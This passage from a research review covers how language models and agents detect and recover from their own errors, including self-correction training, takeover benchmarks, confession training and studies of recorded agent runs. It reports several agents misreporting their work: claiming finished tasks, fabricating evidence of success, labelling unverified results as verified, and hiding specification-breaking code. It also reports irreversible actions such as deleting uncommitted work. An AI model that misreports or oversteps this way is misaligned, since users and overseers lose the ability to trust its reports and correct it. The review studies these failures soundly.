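With $\alpha = 2$, a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 3, two right answers score 2, two wrong answers score 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one scores −1. Whenever $\alpha$ is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, correcting a wrong answer scores more than being right twice, so a model could gain by getting its first answer wrong. That doesn't seem to have happened, because first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. Review raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points after the full training, by 2.6 when the bonus was removed, and by 2.2 when the first stage was skipped.

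Kumar and colleagues report that training with SCoRe improved self-correction in maths by 15.6 points. Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points when it reviewed its answers; after training, it rose by 4.4. About 14.4 of the 15.6 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The results for code are better evidence that SCoRe helps a model correct its mistakes. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that the model repaired rose from about 17% to 32%, and the trained model's accuracy rose by 12.2 points when it reviewed its programs.

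SCoRe also outperformed voting, which many earlier methods had failed to do. With 32 responses per maths problem, a vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half the responses for first answers and half for corrections raised it by 10.5 points. However, the models are old, and the researchers trained only one round of correction.

### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models also learn from rewards, but they can correct themselves without being asked for a second answer. They reason at length before answering, and often return to earlier steps to revise them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this behaviour appeared in an experimental model called R1-Zero.

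DeepSeek began with a model that had learned to predict text and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required format. Training then made responses that scored above the group's average more likely. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more common.

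The best-known example is an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero interrupts its work on an equation, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again. The printed passage is weaker evidence of self-correction than its fame suggests, because the model squares both sides again and the passage ends before the model identifies an error.

The reward doesn't measure whether such passages help. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that checkable rewards usually depend only on the final outcome. If a response is correct, training reinforces everything in it, including a pause that contributed nothing.

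### How much the backtracking corrects

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasoning that models produce after they have already reached an answer, using 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. More than 90% of these later passages kept the same answer or moved between equivalent correct ones. Usually, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The passages made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

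Even a perfect reviewer would confirm every right answer, so a high rate of confirmation is not in itself a fault. A more useful measure is how often the next attempt corrects a wrong answer. Small models that Kang and colleagues trained on reasoning examples did this about 4% to 6% of the time. Raising the share of training examples with a successful correction from 0% to 100% made no consistent difference.

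They also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reasoning grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This would explain how training can increase both visible reflection and accuracy without the reflection causing most of the improvement.

But the method counts nothing before the first complete answer. If a model notices and fixes a wrong step halfway through a solution, the method records only a better first answer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, partly fill this gap by examining checks on intermediate results. In four reasoning models, about 85% to 95% of these checks only confirmed earlier work. They put changes of strategy in a separate category, which they consider important for correction and deliberately left alone when they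 suppressed needless checks. Their result therefore applies to rechecking, and backtracking to try another approach may contribute more to correction.

Reasoning after the first answer still has some value. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The later reasoning had therefore been removing about a fifth of the errors, although some of the drop may have come from the small model that decided when to stop.

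Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *FoE*. They compared the first solution in a model's reasoning with the alternatives that followed, using five models on AIME 2025 and a set of hard science questions. In all ten combinations of model and question set, later solutions replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. Their figures imply that only about 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions led to a right one. This conflicts with the small net gain that Kang and colleagues found, perhaps because the two groups defined a new attempt differently. Both groups found that models rarely corrected a wrong answer.

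An experiment by Jiang, Dong and colleagues suggests that the models can correct more errors than they usually do. The researchers inserted a message into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to signal an early error. While the model was still on its first solution, it genuinely corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it mostly made what the researchers call fake corrections, rewording the text but continuing with the same faulty logic. Because the message signalled the error, this result fits the earlier finding that models can often fix errors once something else has located them.

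Seeing its failed work may even hinder a model. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that small coding models prompted to reflect on a failed program did no better than when they started again without seeing it, and used more text. Since this evidence comes from small models and most of the work on trained reflection concerns maths, neither is a reliable guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

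### Training agents to recover

When an agent makes a mistake, it has to repair the effects on its environment as well as its reasoning. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) began by measuring how often an agent did this without special training. They ran Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use, BFCL-v3 and τ²-bench, and asked GPT-5.6 Terra to mark every clear error and whether a later step had removed the error or its effects. If the agent only claimed to have fixed an error, that did not count as a repair.

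About 84% of runs contained an error. The agent recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps and repaired every error in 14.19% of the runs that had any. On τ²-bench, where the agent must follow a company's rules while talking to a customer, it repaired every error in only 3.37% of the runs that had any. These numbers depend on a single judging model, which may miss errors or classify them differently than a person would.

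ReflectPO turns such failures into practice at recovering:

1. The agent attempts each task eight times.
2. A program looks for places where attempts with the same history diverged and ended with different scores. It also looks for loops, where the same recent actions and results recur.
3. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the relevant part of the run and writes a hint.
4. The harness restores a snapshot of the environment from after the questionable actions, adds the hint, and lets the agent continue.
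5. The agent's new actions earn a positive or negative signal according to whether the final score beats that of the original run.
6. Training removes the hint from the text, so that the agent learns to take those actions unprompted.

In one example, the agent had to approve or reject product reviews. It deleted one review as instructed and declared the job complete, but overlooked another that was still pending. The hint told it to check the author's account and then decide. The score rose from 0.75 to about 0.92 in the new run.

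Training with ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 39.6 to 45.4, while Reinforce++, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, reached 41.3. About half of ReflectPO's advantage came from a better way of assigning credit to individual actions, and the rest appeared when Li and Cai added the recovery runs.

ReflectPO improved recovery only slightly. Its step recovery rate was 2.49 points higher than that of Reinforce++, which had left the rate largely unchanged. The agent trained with ReflectPO recovered from roughly one error in five. It also made fewer errors, which helps explain how its task scores could rise more than its recovery rate.

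In one successful recovery, the agent had to set a budget limit in dollars equivalent to 20,000 renminbi. It requested the conversion and set the limit in the same step, so it entered 20,000. On its next turn it compared the two results, recognised the mistake and changed the limit to 2,857.14. The error was easy to undo because the new value fully replaced the old one.

### Confessions

A model that can't repair an error might still report it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a "confession", after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model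 isn't penalized for admitting a failure.

In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model acknowledged that it had not met the requirement, but the letter was left uncorrected. OpenAI says that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior".

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. Read literally, that is a share of all responses, so the share of failures it did not confess would be higher. If it had broken instructions in half of its responses, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of the time it broke them.

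Most of the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confession training is therefore best suited to shortcuts the model can recognise. It would help little with a false belief like that of the agent waiting for Alex Turner. Even when a model recognises a shortcut, it may not disclose it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that nearly every coding agent that cheated had recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but how much they told the user varied widely between models. Some described a special case in the code as a "compatibility value" without admitting that it broke the specification.

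A harness could prompt the model for a confession before carrying out an action, and hold the action if the model reports a problem. OpenAI tested confessions as a way to monitor models, so how well this would prevent damage is unknown.

### Unfamiliar errors and real deployments

Evidence is mixed on whether self-correction training transfers to new tasks and errors. Training with SCoRe on one set of short programming problems, MBPP, improved performance on another, HumanEval. Training with ReflectPO in simulated tool environments improved performance on two separate benchmarks, and the trained model recovered more often than the untrained one in all five categories of error that Li and Cai examined. But the new tasks were similar in kind to the training tasks, and neither experiment withheld a type of error from training to test whether the model could handle it later. The paired-answer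 experiment gives reason for caution, because even errors from an earlier version of the same model were different enough to make practice on them ineffective.

Training models to admit errors may generalize more widely than training them to fix errors. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes also became more likely to admit hidden objectives. The paper's own method trains a removable add-on to do the reporting, so that honesty training can't alter the model's ordinary work.

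A training experiment also needs errors that a program can score and an environment that can be restored. Li and Cai could return to a snapshot and try another continuation, which a real deployment often doesn't allow. Errors that are discovered weeks later, or that nobody thought to test for, don't affect the reward. For example, if the reward had been based only on the repository and the server, a late success in the renamed-account run would have reinforced the renaming too.

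## Benchmarks that hand an agent its own failed work

Most agent benchmarks score only the final result, so an agent that makes five errors and repairs them all gets the same score as one that makes none, and an agent that repairs every error but runs out of time scores no better than one that noticed nothing. Partial credit helps only a little. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the best agents on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, earned 77.7% of the partial credit but completed only 44.3% of the tasks. They attribute the gap to a few uncorrected steps per task, but the scores can't show whether the agents missed an error, failed to fix it or never got that far.

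To measure recovery directly, researchers have begun to start agents in the middle of runs that have already gone wrong.

### How a takeover test works

A takeover test starts from a recording of a failed run and has four steps:

1. Annotators find the root-cause step.
2. The harness restores the original starting state and replays the recorded actions up to a chosen point after that step.
3. An agent receives the task and the history as though it had done the work itself. It gets no warning and carries on.
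4. The researchers score whether it notices the problem and, separately, whether it completes the task.

Takeover depth is the number of steps between the root cause and the takeover. In the renamed-account run, an agent that took over at depth 0 would find one account under a false name. At depth 20 it would also inherit a message to the wrong colleague and a history of waiting for an answer.

Replay works only if the same actions always lead to the same state. Researchers therefore use simulated computers and turn off automatic updates and notifications. This makes the test repeatable, but it leaves out colleagues who reply unpredictably and records that other people change in the meantime.

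### Starting from another model's failure

An early benchmark of this kind came from Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes how the company gave GPT-4o mini a set of command-line tasks, kept the runs that failed, and had five other models continue from them. These models solved 26.3% of the tasks on average from a clean start and 11.2% from the failed runs. Part of the drop may come from the choice of tasks, since the ones GPT-4o mini failed were probably harder than average.

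The ranking changed too. Claude 4 Sonnet was first from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third in recovery. GPT-5 solved only 20.2% from a clean start but came first in recovery.

Letta also varied what the models were given. They did worse with the altered files and a summary of the earlier actions than with the files alone, and worst with the full list of actions. This fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that errors in a model's history lead to more errors. It also suits Letta's business, which includes managing what agents keep in their context. Because GPT-4o mini made the errors, the test can't show whether a model detects its own.

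In other benchmarks, a model has to diagnose a failed run instead of continuing it. *AgentDebug* introduced AgentErrorBench in 2025 for this purpose. Its code repository, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, lists 200 annotated failures: 100 from ALFWorld, 50 from GAIA and 50 from WebShop. When a debugging system located the root cause and told the agent how to correct it, task success rose by 26% in relative terms. *CUADebug* (2026) found a similar benefit for agents that operate a desktop, mostly on failures by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In both cases, something other than the agent had noticed the error first, so these results measure how well agents repair errors with help.

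### Takeover within five steps

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,216 takeover cases built from the failures of 12 desktop agents. The agents under test took over at depths of 0, 1, 3 or 5. Success fell as depth grew, from 46.1% at depth 1 to 33.5% at depth 5 for Qwen3-VL-Plus, and from 16.5% to 11.2% for GPT 5.1. The drop from depth 0 is harder to interpret, because the paper describes depth 0 both as the state right after the error and as a history with no error.

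At depth 1, GPT 5.1 completed 16.5% of tasks alone and 44.2% when a second model, Jedi-7B, worked out where on the screen to click. The pair noticed 34.6% of errors, barely more than the 33.9% GPT 5.1 noticed alone. Completion scores in a takeover test therefore depend heavily on an agent's general ability to operate a computer.

Success also varied with the type of error. Averaged over the agents tested, it was 45.4% after a typing error but 12.7% after the agent had worked on the wrong file, slide or range of cells. These averages come from only 21 and 40 failed runs, respectively. Bu and colleagues disclose that they work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models in the comparison.

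### How CUA-Recovery was built

An error can stay hidden for more than five steps. Hu and colleagues extended the takeover depth to 25 steps and used longer tasks. Their agents worked on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, such as email, banking and online shopping. The researchers joined shorter tasks so that a result from one became an input to the next. A program carried out each combined task and recorded the correct value at every step, so the researchers could trace a failure to the first wrong value.

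Six agents produced 619 failed runs on 100 test tasks. In one example, the user asked for his usual order from a restaurant chain. Kimi-K3 failed to open his order history at step 3, kept going, and at step 43 falsely reported that it had finished.

Experts repaired any unrelated mistakes that preceded the root cause, so each history contained only one mistake. The harness then replayed the runs to depths of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, producing 2,250 states for people to verify. Each agent resumed its own failed runs, with up to 100 more steps and three tries. A separate model judged from the agent's first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover whether the agent had recognised a problem in the earlier work.

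The table shows the percentage of errors noticed, followed by the percentage of tasks completed in at least one of the three tries.

| Agent | States | Depth 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 |
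| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 24.7 / 6.4 | 28.3 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 25.8 / 1.2 | 21.4 / 0.0 | 23.9 / 0.0 | 18.5 / 0.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 15.6 / 0.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 26.1 / 0.9 | 20.4 / 0.0 | 22.4 / 0.0 | 14.1 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 0.0 | 19.4 / 0.0 |

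No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its errors at any depth or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks. But the three strongest agents account for only 383 of the 2,250 states, so their figures are rough. For instance, one success in 13 cases would give Claude's 7.7% at depth 20.

### Why strong agents missed their own errors

Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the original, shorter tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. OpenCUA-72B solved only 5.1% from a clean start but noticed up to 26.1% of its errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to do a task is a poor guide to whether it will notice its errors.

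The agents behind these scores faced different errors. Each agent was tested only on states from its own failed runs, so the test leaves out errors it caught and fixed in time. A strong agent's remaining failures probably contain subtler errors than a weak agent's. Kimi-K3's 18.5% is the share it noticed of errors that had already made it fail once, so it doesn't mean that Kimi-K3 misses four out of five errors in ordinary work.

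Noticing an error also helped only slightly. Averaged across the six agents, 15.6% of individual runs succeeded when the agent had recognised the problem and 12.2% when it hadn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the wrong data in place, or fixed only some of its consequences.

These two averages don't fit the table. The best agent's success rate is above 30% in both groups, but in the table no agent completed more than 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three tries. The success rate for single tries can't be higher than the share of tasks completed at least once in three. One passage in the paper refers to success in all three runs, which would explain the conflict, but the stated definition is success in at least one.

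Some tasks may also have been impossible to complete by the time of the takeover. EvoCUA-32B once counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, then ordered nine trophies, a purchase Hu and colleagues describe as irreversible. Their definition of a root cause requires the task to have been solvable before the error but doesn't require it to still be solvable at the takeover, so the completion scores may understate how well agents can recover from fixable errors.

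A judging model, GPT-5.6 Terra, produced the completion scores. It agreed with human judges on 75 of 80 tasks and failed the other five, which the humans had passed, so it is slightly strict. All 80 tasks came from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and EvoCUA-32B, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the model judges stronger agents. The check covered only completion, not awareness.

### Errors that surface late

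Errors in CUA-Recovery surfaced a median of 17 steps after the root cause, and 78.1% took at least three steps to surface. In 60% of the failures where the error surfaced, the first clear evidence came at the final step, often when the agent reported a result it hadn't achieved. The 17-step median therefore partly reflects how long the runs lasted.

Agents kept only the 20 most recent screenshots in their context. At depth 25, the screenshot from the root-cause step had dropped out, but the resulting wrong entry was still in a file or database. Between depths 20 and 25, GPT 5.5 noticed more errors (up from 16.2% to 21.0%) but completed fewer tasks (down from 25.5% to 18.9%). Claude's scores moved the same way. Hu and colleagues suggest that the symptoms were easier to see by then but the cause was harder to reconstruct.

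This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The groups are small, and Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B became worse at noticing errors over the same interval. The failures also differ between depths, because the researchers left out any takeover that came after the error had become explicit. The number of states falls from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth 25, and the remaining states contain the errors that stayed hidden longest.

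The test leaves out the easier cases, in which an agent has already run into clear evidence of its error, and this also helps explain the low awareness scores. In many of the others, nothing on the screen contradicted the agent, so it would have had to go back and check a decision that still looked right.

Some agents missed evidence in plain view. EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command, but nothing reached the terminal. The screen showed an empty prompt, yet the agent assumed the command was still running and waited 96 times in a row until it ran out of steps.

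### Injected errors and agents' own errors

Inserting an error into a successful run is an easier way to test or train recovery. In GUI-Reflection, a set of phone tasks built this way, a correction immediately follows each inserted error. Another common source is AgentNet, a collection of human demonstrations that includes people's mistakes. Hu and colleagues labelled 100 runs from each and estimated that execution errors, such as clicking the wrong button or mistyping a value, made up 71.2% of root causes in GUI-Reflection and 84.3% in AgentNet.

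Execution errors made up only 19.1% of the agents' own failures. Planning and perception errors, such as opening the tax return for the wrong year, made up 57.3%. In the rest, the agent stopped too early or ran out of steps. Hu and colleagues count actions that achieve nothing as perception errors. Counting them as execution errors instead would raise the execution share to 31.7%, still far below the share in the other two collections. *CUADebug* gives some independent support, since reasoning and control errors made up 53.9% of its failures.

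Doing well on injected errors may therefore show mainly that an agent can spot a slip whose effect appears on the next screen. Slips are the easier kind of error to catch, as they were in the studies of people.

Bu and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from corrections of agents' errors than from corrections of people's errors. They trained the same small model on two sets of 100,000 examples. Each set contained 90,000 human demonstrations and 10,000 examples of someone noticing and correcting an error, with the errors made by people in one set and by agents in the other. The model completed 19.5% of takeover tasks when trained on corrections of agents' errors, 11.5% when trained on corrections of people's errors, and 10.4% when trained without corrections. In a related experiment, raising the share of corrections from 10% to 30% left the model worse at ordinary tasks than when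 it was trained without any.

### Training on recovered runs

Hu and colleagues also turned failures on 377 other tasks into training examples. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B resumed each failed run with a hint that identified the faulty step. After eight failed attempts, the hint added the evidence that conflicted with the agent's belief, and after eight more, it named the affected data. If these also failed, a teacher model made one attempt. The researchers kept only continuations that passed the task's final check, and removed the hints, as ReflectPO does. They then trained Qwen to imitate the resulting 8,577 recoveries.

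To test whether any extra training would have helped as much, they trained a second copy on the same amount of text from successful runs. The first three columns give averages over all depths on Qwen's own failures, and the last gives results on the original tasks, started from scratch. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Errors noticed | Partial credit | Tasks completed | Clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
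| None | 19.9 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| Successful runs | 23.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| Recovered runs | 35.2 | 16.1 | 1.9 | 24.5 |

Training on recovered runs helped much more than training on successful ones. The benefit extended to Odysseys, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, where completion from a clean start rose from 24.1% to 34.9%. Some of the gain may come from copying the teacher, which made 3,350 attempts. Training improved the model's ability to notice problems far more than its ability to finish tasks. The trained model still completed fewer than 2% of the tasks in its predecessor's failed runs, and none at depths of 20 or more.

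On Kimi-K3's failures, where both models started from identical states, the trained model completed 16.6% of tasks at depth 0 and Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. At depth 20, Kimi-K3 did better, completing 23.1% compared with 15.2% for the trained model.

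## Errors and recoveries in recorded agent runs

A takeover test starts from a failure, so it can't show how many errors an agent caught before they did any harm. Recordings of ordinary runs can, as long as the collection includes runs that succeeded. Two recent studies of such recordings seem to disagree, mostly because the researchers chose different runs and counted different errors. In one, agents fixed about half of their errors without help. In the other, which covers 95 runs, no agent fully removed the error the researchers were following.

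### How often agents fix their own errors

Duan and colleagues built the ReInBench dataset from 1,259 recorded runs. In 986 of them, agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 did desktop tasks such as editing documents and spreadsheets. In the other 273, an agent based on GPT-5 did tasks on websites. Two language models marked the errors separately, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as recovered only if the recording later showed that the agent had removed it or got past it.

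The agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725 of them. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on the web. The median recovery came two steps after the error on desktop tasks and three steps after on the web. The lower recovery rate on the web may have causes other than the web itself, since those runs used a different model and harness. Their recordings also had no screenshots, so some recoveries may have left no evidence.

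The medians cover only errors that agents fixed. Agents usually noticed these errors within about a step, but the slowest recovery took 78 steps. Of the desktop errors that agents visibly noticed and eventually fixed, 73.3% were fixed within two steps of being noticed. In another 172 recoveries, the recording showed no separate moment when the agent noticed the error.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about one error per run and recovered from 65.9% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet made nearly two per run and recovered from 45.6%. The gap in recovery was about the same on tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, so a difference in tasks doesn't explain it.

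Agents finished 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. One remaining error can be enough to fail a task, which would explain why partial recovery looks no better than none. The partial-recovery group may also have had harder tasks, since a run needs at least two errors to count as partial recovery but only one to count as no recovery.

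For the same reason, we can't tell from these figures how much recovery raises the chance of success. Easy tasks may be easier to finish, and their errors may be easier to fix. Agents still failed in 40% of the runs where they fixed every marked error, either because something else stopped them or because the annotators missed the error that caused the failure.

### Do agents learn from an error they have fixed?

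Duan and colleagues also measured how often an agent that had recovered from one error recovered from a later one in the same run. The rate was 76.0% when the later error was of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field again, and 47.5% when it was of a different type. They suggest that the agent reuses what it learned from the earlier recovery.

The same pattern would appear if some types of error were just easier to fix. Suppose half of all errors are of a type that agents fix 90% of the time, half are of a type that they fix 20% of the time, and agents learn nothing. The overall recovery rate would be 55%, about the same as on the desktop tasks. But most errors that an agent has already fixed once are of the easy type:

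$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.2} \approx 82\%$$

If both types are equally likely to recur, agents that learn nothing would fix about 77% of the repeats ($0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.2$), slightly more than the 76.0% Duan and colleagues observed.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the first and later errors of each type, or repeats that followed a successful recovery with repeats that followed a failed one. Duan and colleagues included only pairs in which the agent had fixed the earlier error. They also paired each fixed error with every later repeat of it, so an agent that made and fixed the same error five times would add ten pairs to the total of 613. Such a run would suggest that the agent was good at fixing the error but had not learned to avoid it.

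The speed of recovery is no better evidence. In 79.4% of pairs of same-type errors where the agent fixed both, the later fix took no more steps than the earlier one, but that figure includes ties, which are likely when a typical recovery takes two steps.

### Why failed runs make recovery look rare

Wang and colleagues, at Villanova University, studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were questions that required web research. For each run, an annotator looked for the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, then traced its effects through the log.

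These errors tended to occur early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. About 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as claiming to have looked something up. In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72%, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, or 88%, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified.

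An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the effects of the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

Wang and colleagues found no full recoveries almost entirely because of how they chose the errors. If an agent had fully removed an error, that error could not have caused the final failure, so the annotator would not have selected it. Even if an agent fixed nine errors in ten, and each remaining error made a run fail, a study like this one would find no full recoveries. The figures for unused evidence have a similar limit, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent used the evidence and succeeded.

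Some of the failed runs contained recoveries. In 88 of the failed runs, people had already marked the step they considered decisive. The annotator placed the origin of the failure later than they had in 11 of these. Wang and colleagues checked the 11 runs and found that in most of them, the step people had marked was a real error, but the agents had repaired it and a different error had caused the failure.

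Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and no person annotated the same runs with the same instructions. The closest check is to compare Claude's choices with the steps that people had marked, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. Judgements about what an agent should have noticed are harder to check, and knowing that the run failed may distort them, as it can for human accident investigators.

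Wang and colleagues also asked whether restoring the agent to its state just before the error would by itself have prevented the failure. The annotator judged that it would have in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the cause was the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the error. These runs should have been well suited to restoring, because almost none of the agents had changed anything outside their own system. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements.

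The agents did not cause all of the failures. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the lead agent, and the run crashed, so the agent had no chance to recover. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found these crashes with a text search of the full dataset, so this result does not depend on the model's annotations.

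### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

A third study, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes both outcomes and helps reconcile the other two. It examined 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. The runs covered seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each with three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people checked each one against the full recording.

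In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. In the 1,184 failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, while the runs lasted a median of 27 steps. Zhao and colleagues also marked the point after which they saw no correct attempt at recovery. That point came a median of one step after the decisive error. Recovery may still have been possible later, but no agent managed it.

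In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong directory. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the version control program reported that the agent was not in a repository.

That error seems different from most errors that agents fix within two steps, where the next screen often shows that something is wrong. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the decisive errors to misusing available information or failing to check it, most often by acting on an untested assumption. Agents therefore seem to be like people, who catch many slips quickly but tend to keep a false belief. As a result, a dataset with many slips will show much more recovery than one made up of errors that ruined a run.

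Zhao and colleagues report that agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. This gap probably overstates the difference in the agents' attentiveness. In failed runs, the researchers counted only responses before the point of no recovery, which came at a median of about step 12. The first visible sign of failure came at about step 16, so many of these agents may have had no signal to respond to in time.

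After the point of no recovery, only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly. In 24%, the agent spent most of the remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. In 26%, it claimed success with made-up evidence, and the fabrication usually began at or after that point. A harness therefore can't rely on the agent's own report to detect a failed run.

### Errors in everyday use

Real coding sessions, unlike benchmark runs, have a user who can object. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 cases in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. In 90.5% of these, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 cases (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work.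 The count of 11 is rough because the model's severity ratings matched those of experts only 64% of the time.

The log showed how the problem ended in only 1,504 cases. Of these problems, the agent fixed 91.49% after the developer objected and 2.99% unprompted. The 2.99% is not a self-correction rate, because Tang and colleagues looked for problems that developers had commented on. A developer would have had no reason to mention a typing error that the agent corrected on the next step. The sessions also come from developers who chose to publish their logs.

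In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify about a million tool calls that customers' agents had made with its Claude models. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way.

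The figure for human involvement is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement also doesn't mean that someone approved each action. People were involved in some way in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

If the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain uses, such as customer service, so many agents may never take one while others take them often. The classification shows only whether someone could reverse an action, not whether anyone did. For example, the agent that changed its account's name to Alex Turner could have changed it back but never did.

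In Anthropic's data on its coding product, Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. They appear to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. This works if they notice an error while it can still be reversed, but it doesn't protect against an action that takes effect at once.

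People most often interrupted Claude Code to provide missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic could not tell whether it stopped at the right moments.

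### When to intervene and when to wait

If agents fix about half of their errors within a few steps, a harness that intervenes after every error will often interrupt a recovery already under way, while one that always waits will let the agent build on the other half.

Intervention can help in practice. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a second model regularly reads a coding agent's trace. When it finds a problem, such as a loop or an ignored instruction, it adds specific advice to the agent's input. In a 15-day trial, Meta switched the system on for half of its traffic. The agents that received advice had fewer failed tool calls, and engineers had to step in less often.

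Nanda and colleagues also report that about 90% of agents recovered after a single intervention, but that figure is less informative. It leaves out conversations that needed more than one intervention, where the recovery rate was about 80%. The judging model also looked at the next 15 steps, which gave agents plenty of time to recover without the advice. The comparison between the two halves of the traffic avoids this problem.

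In other experiments, intervening did serious harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, the model rated the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's input.

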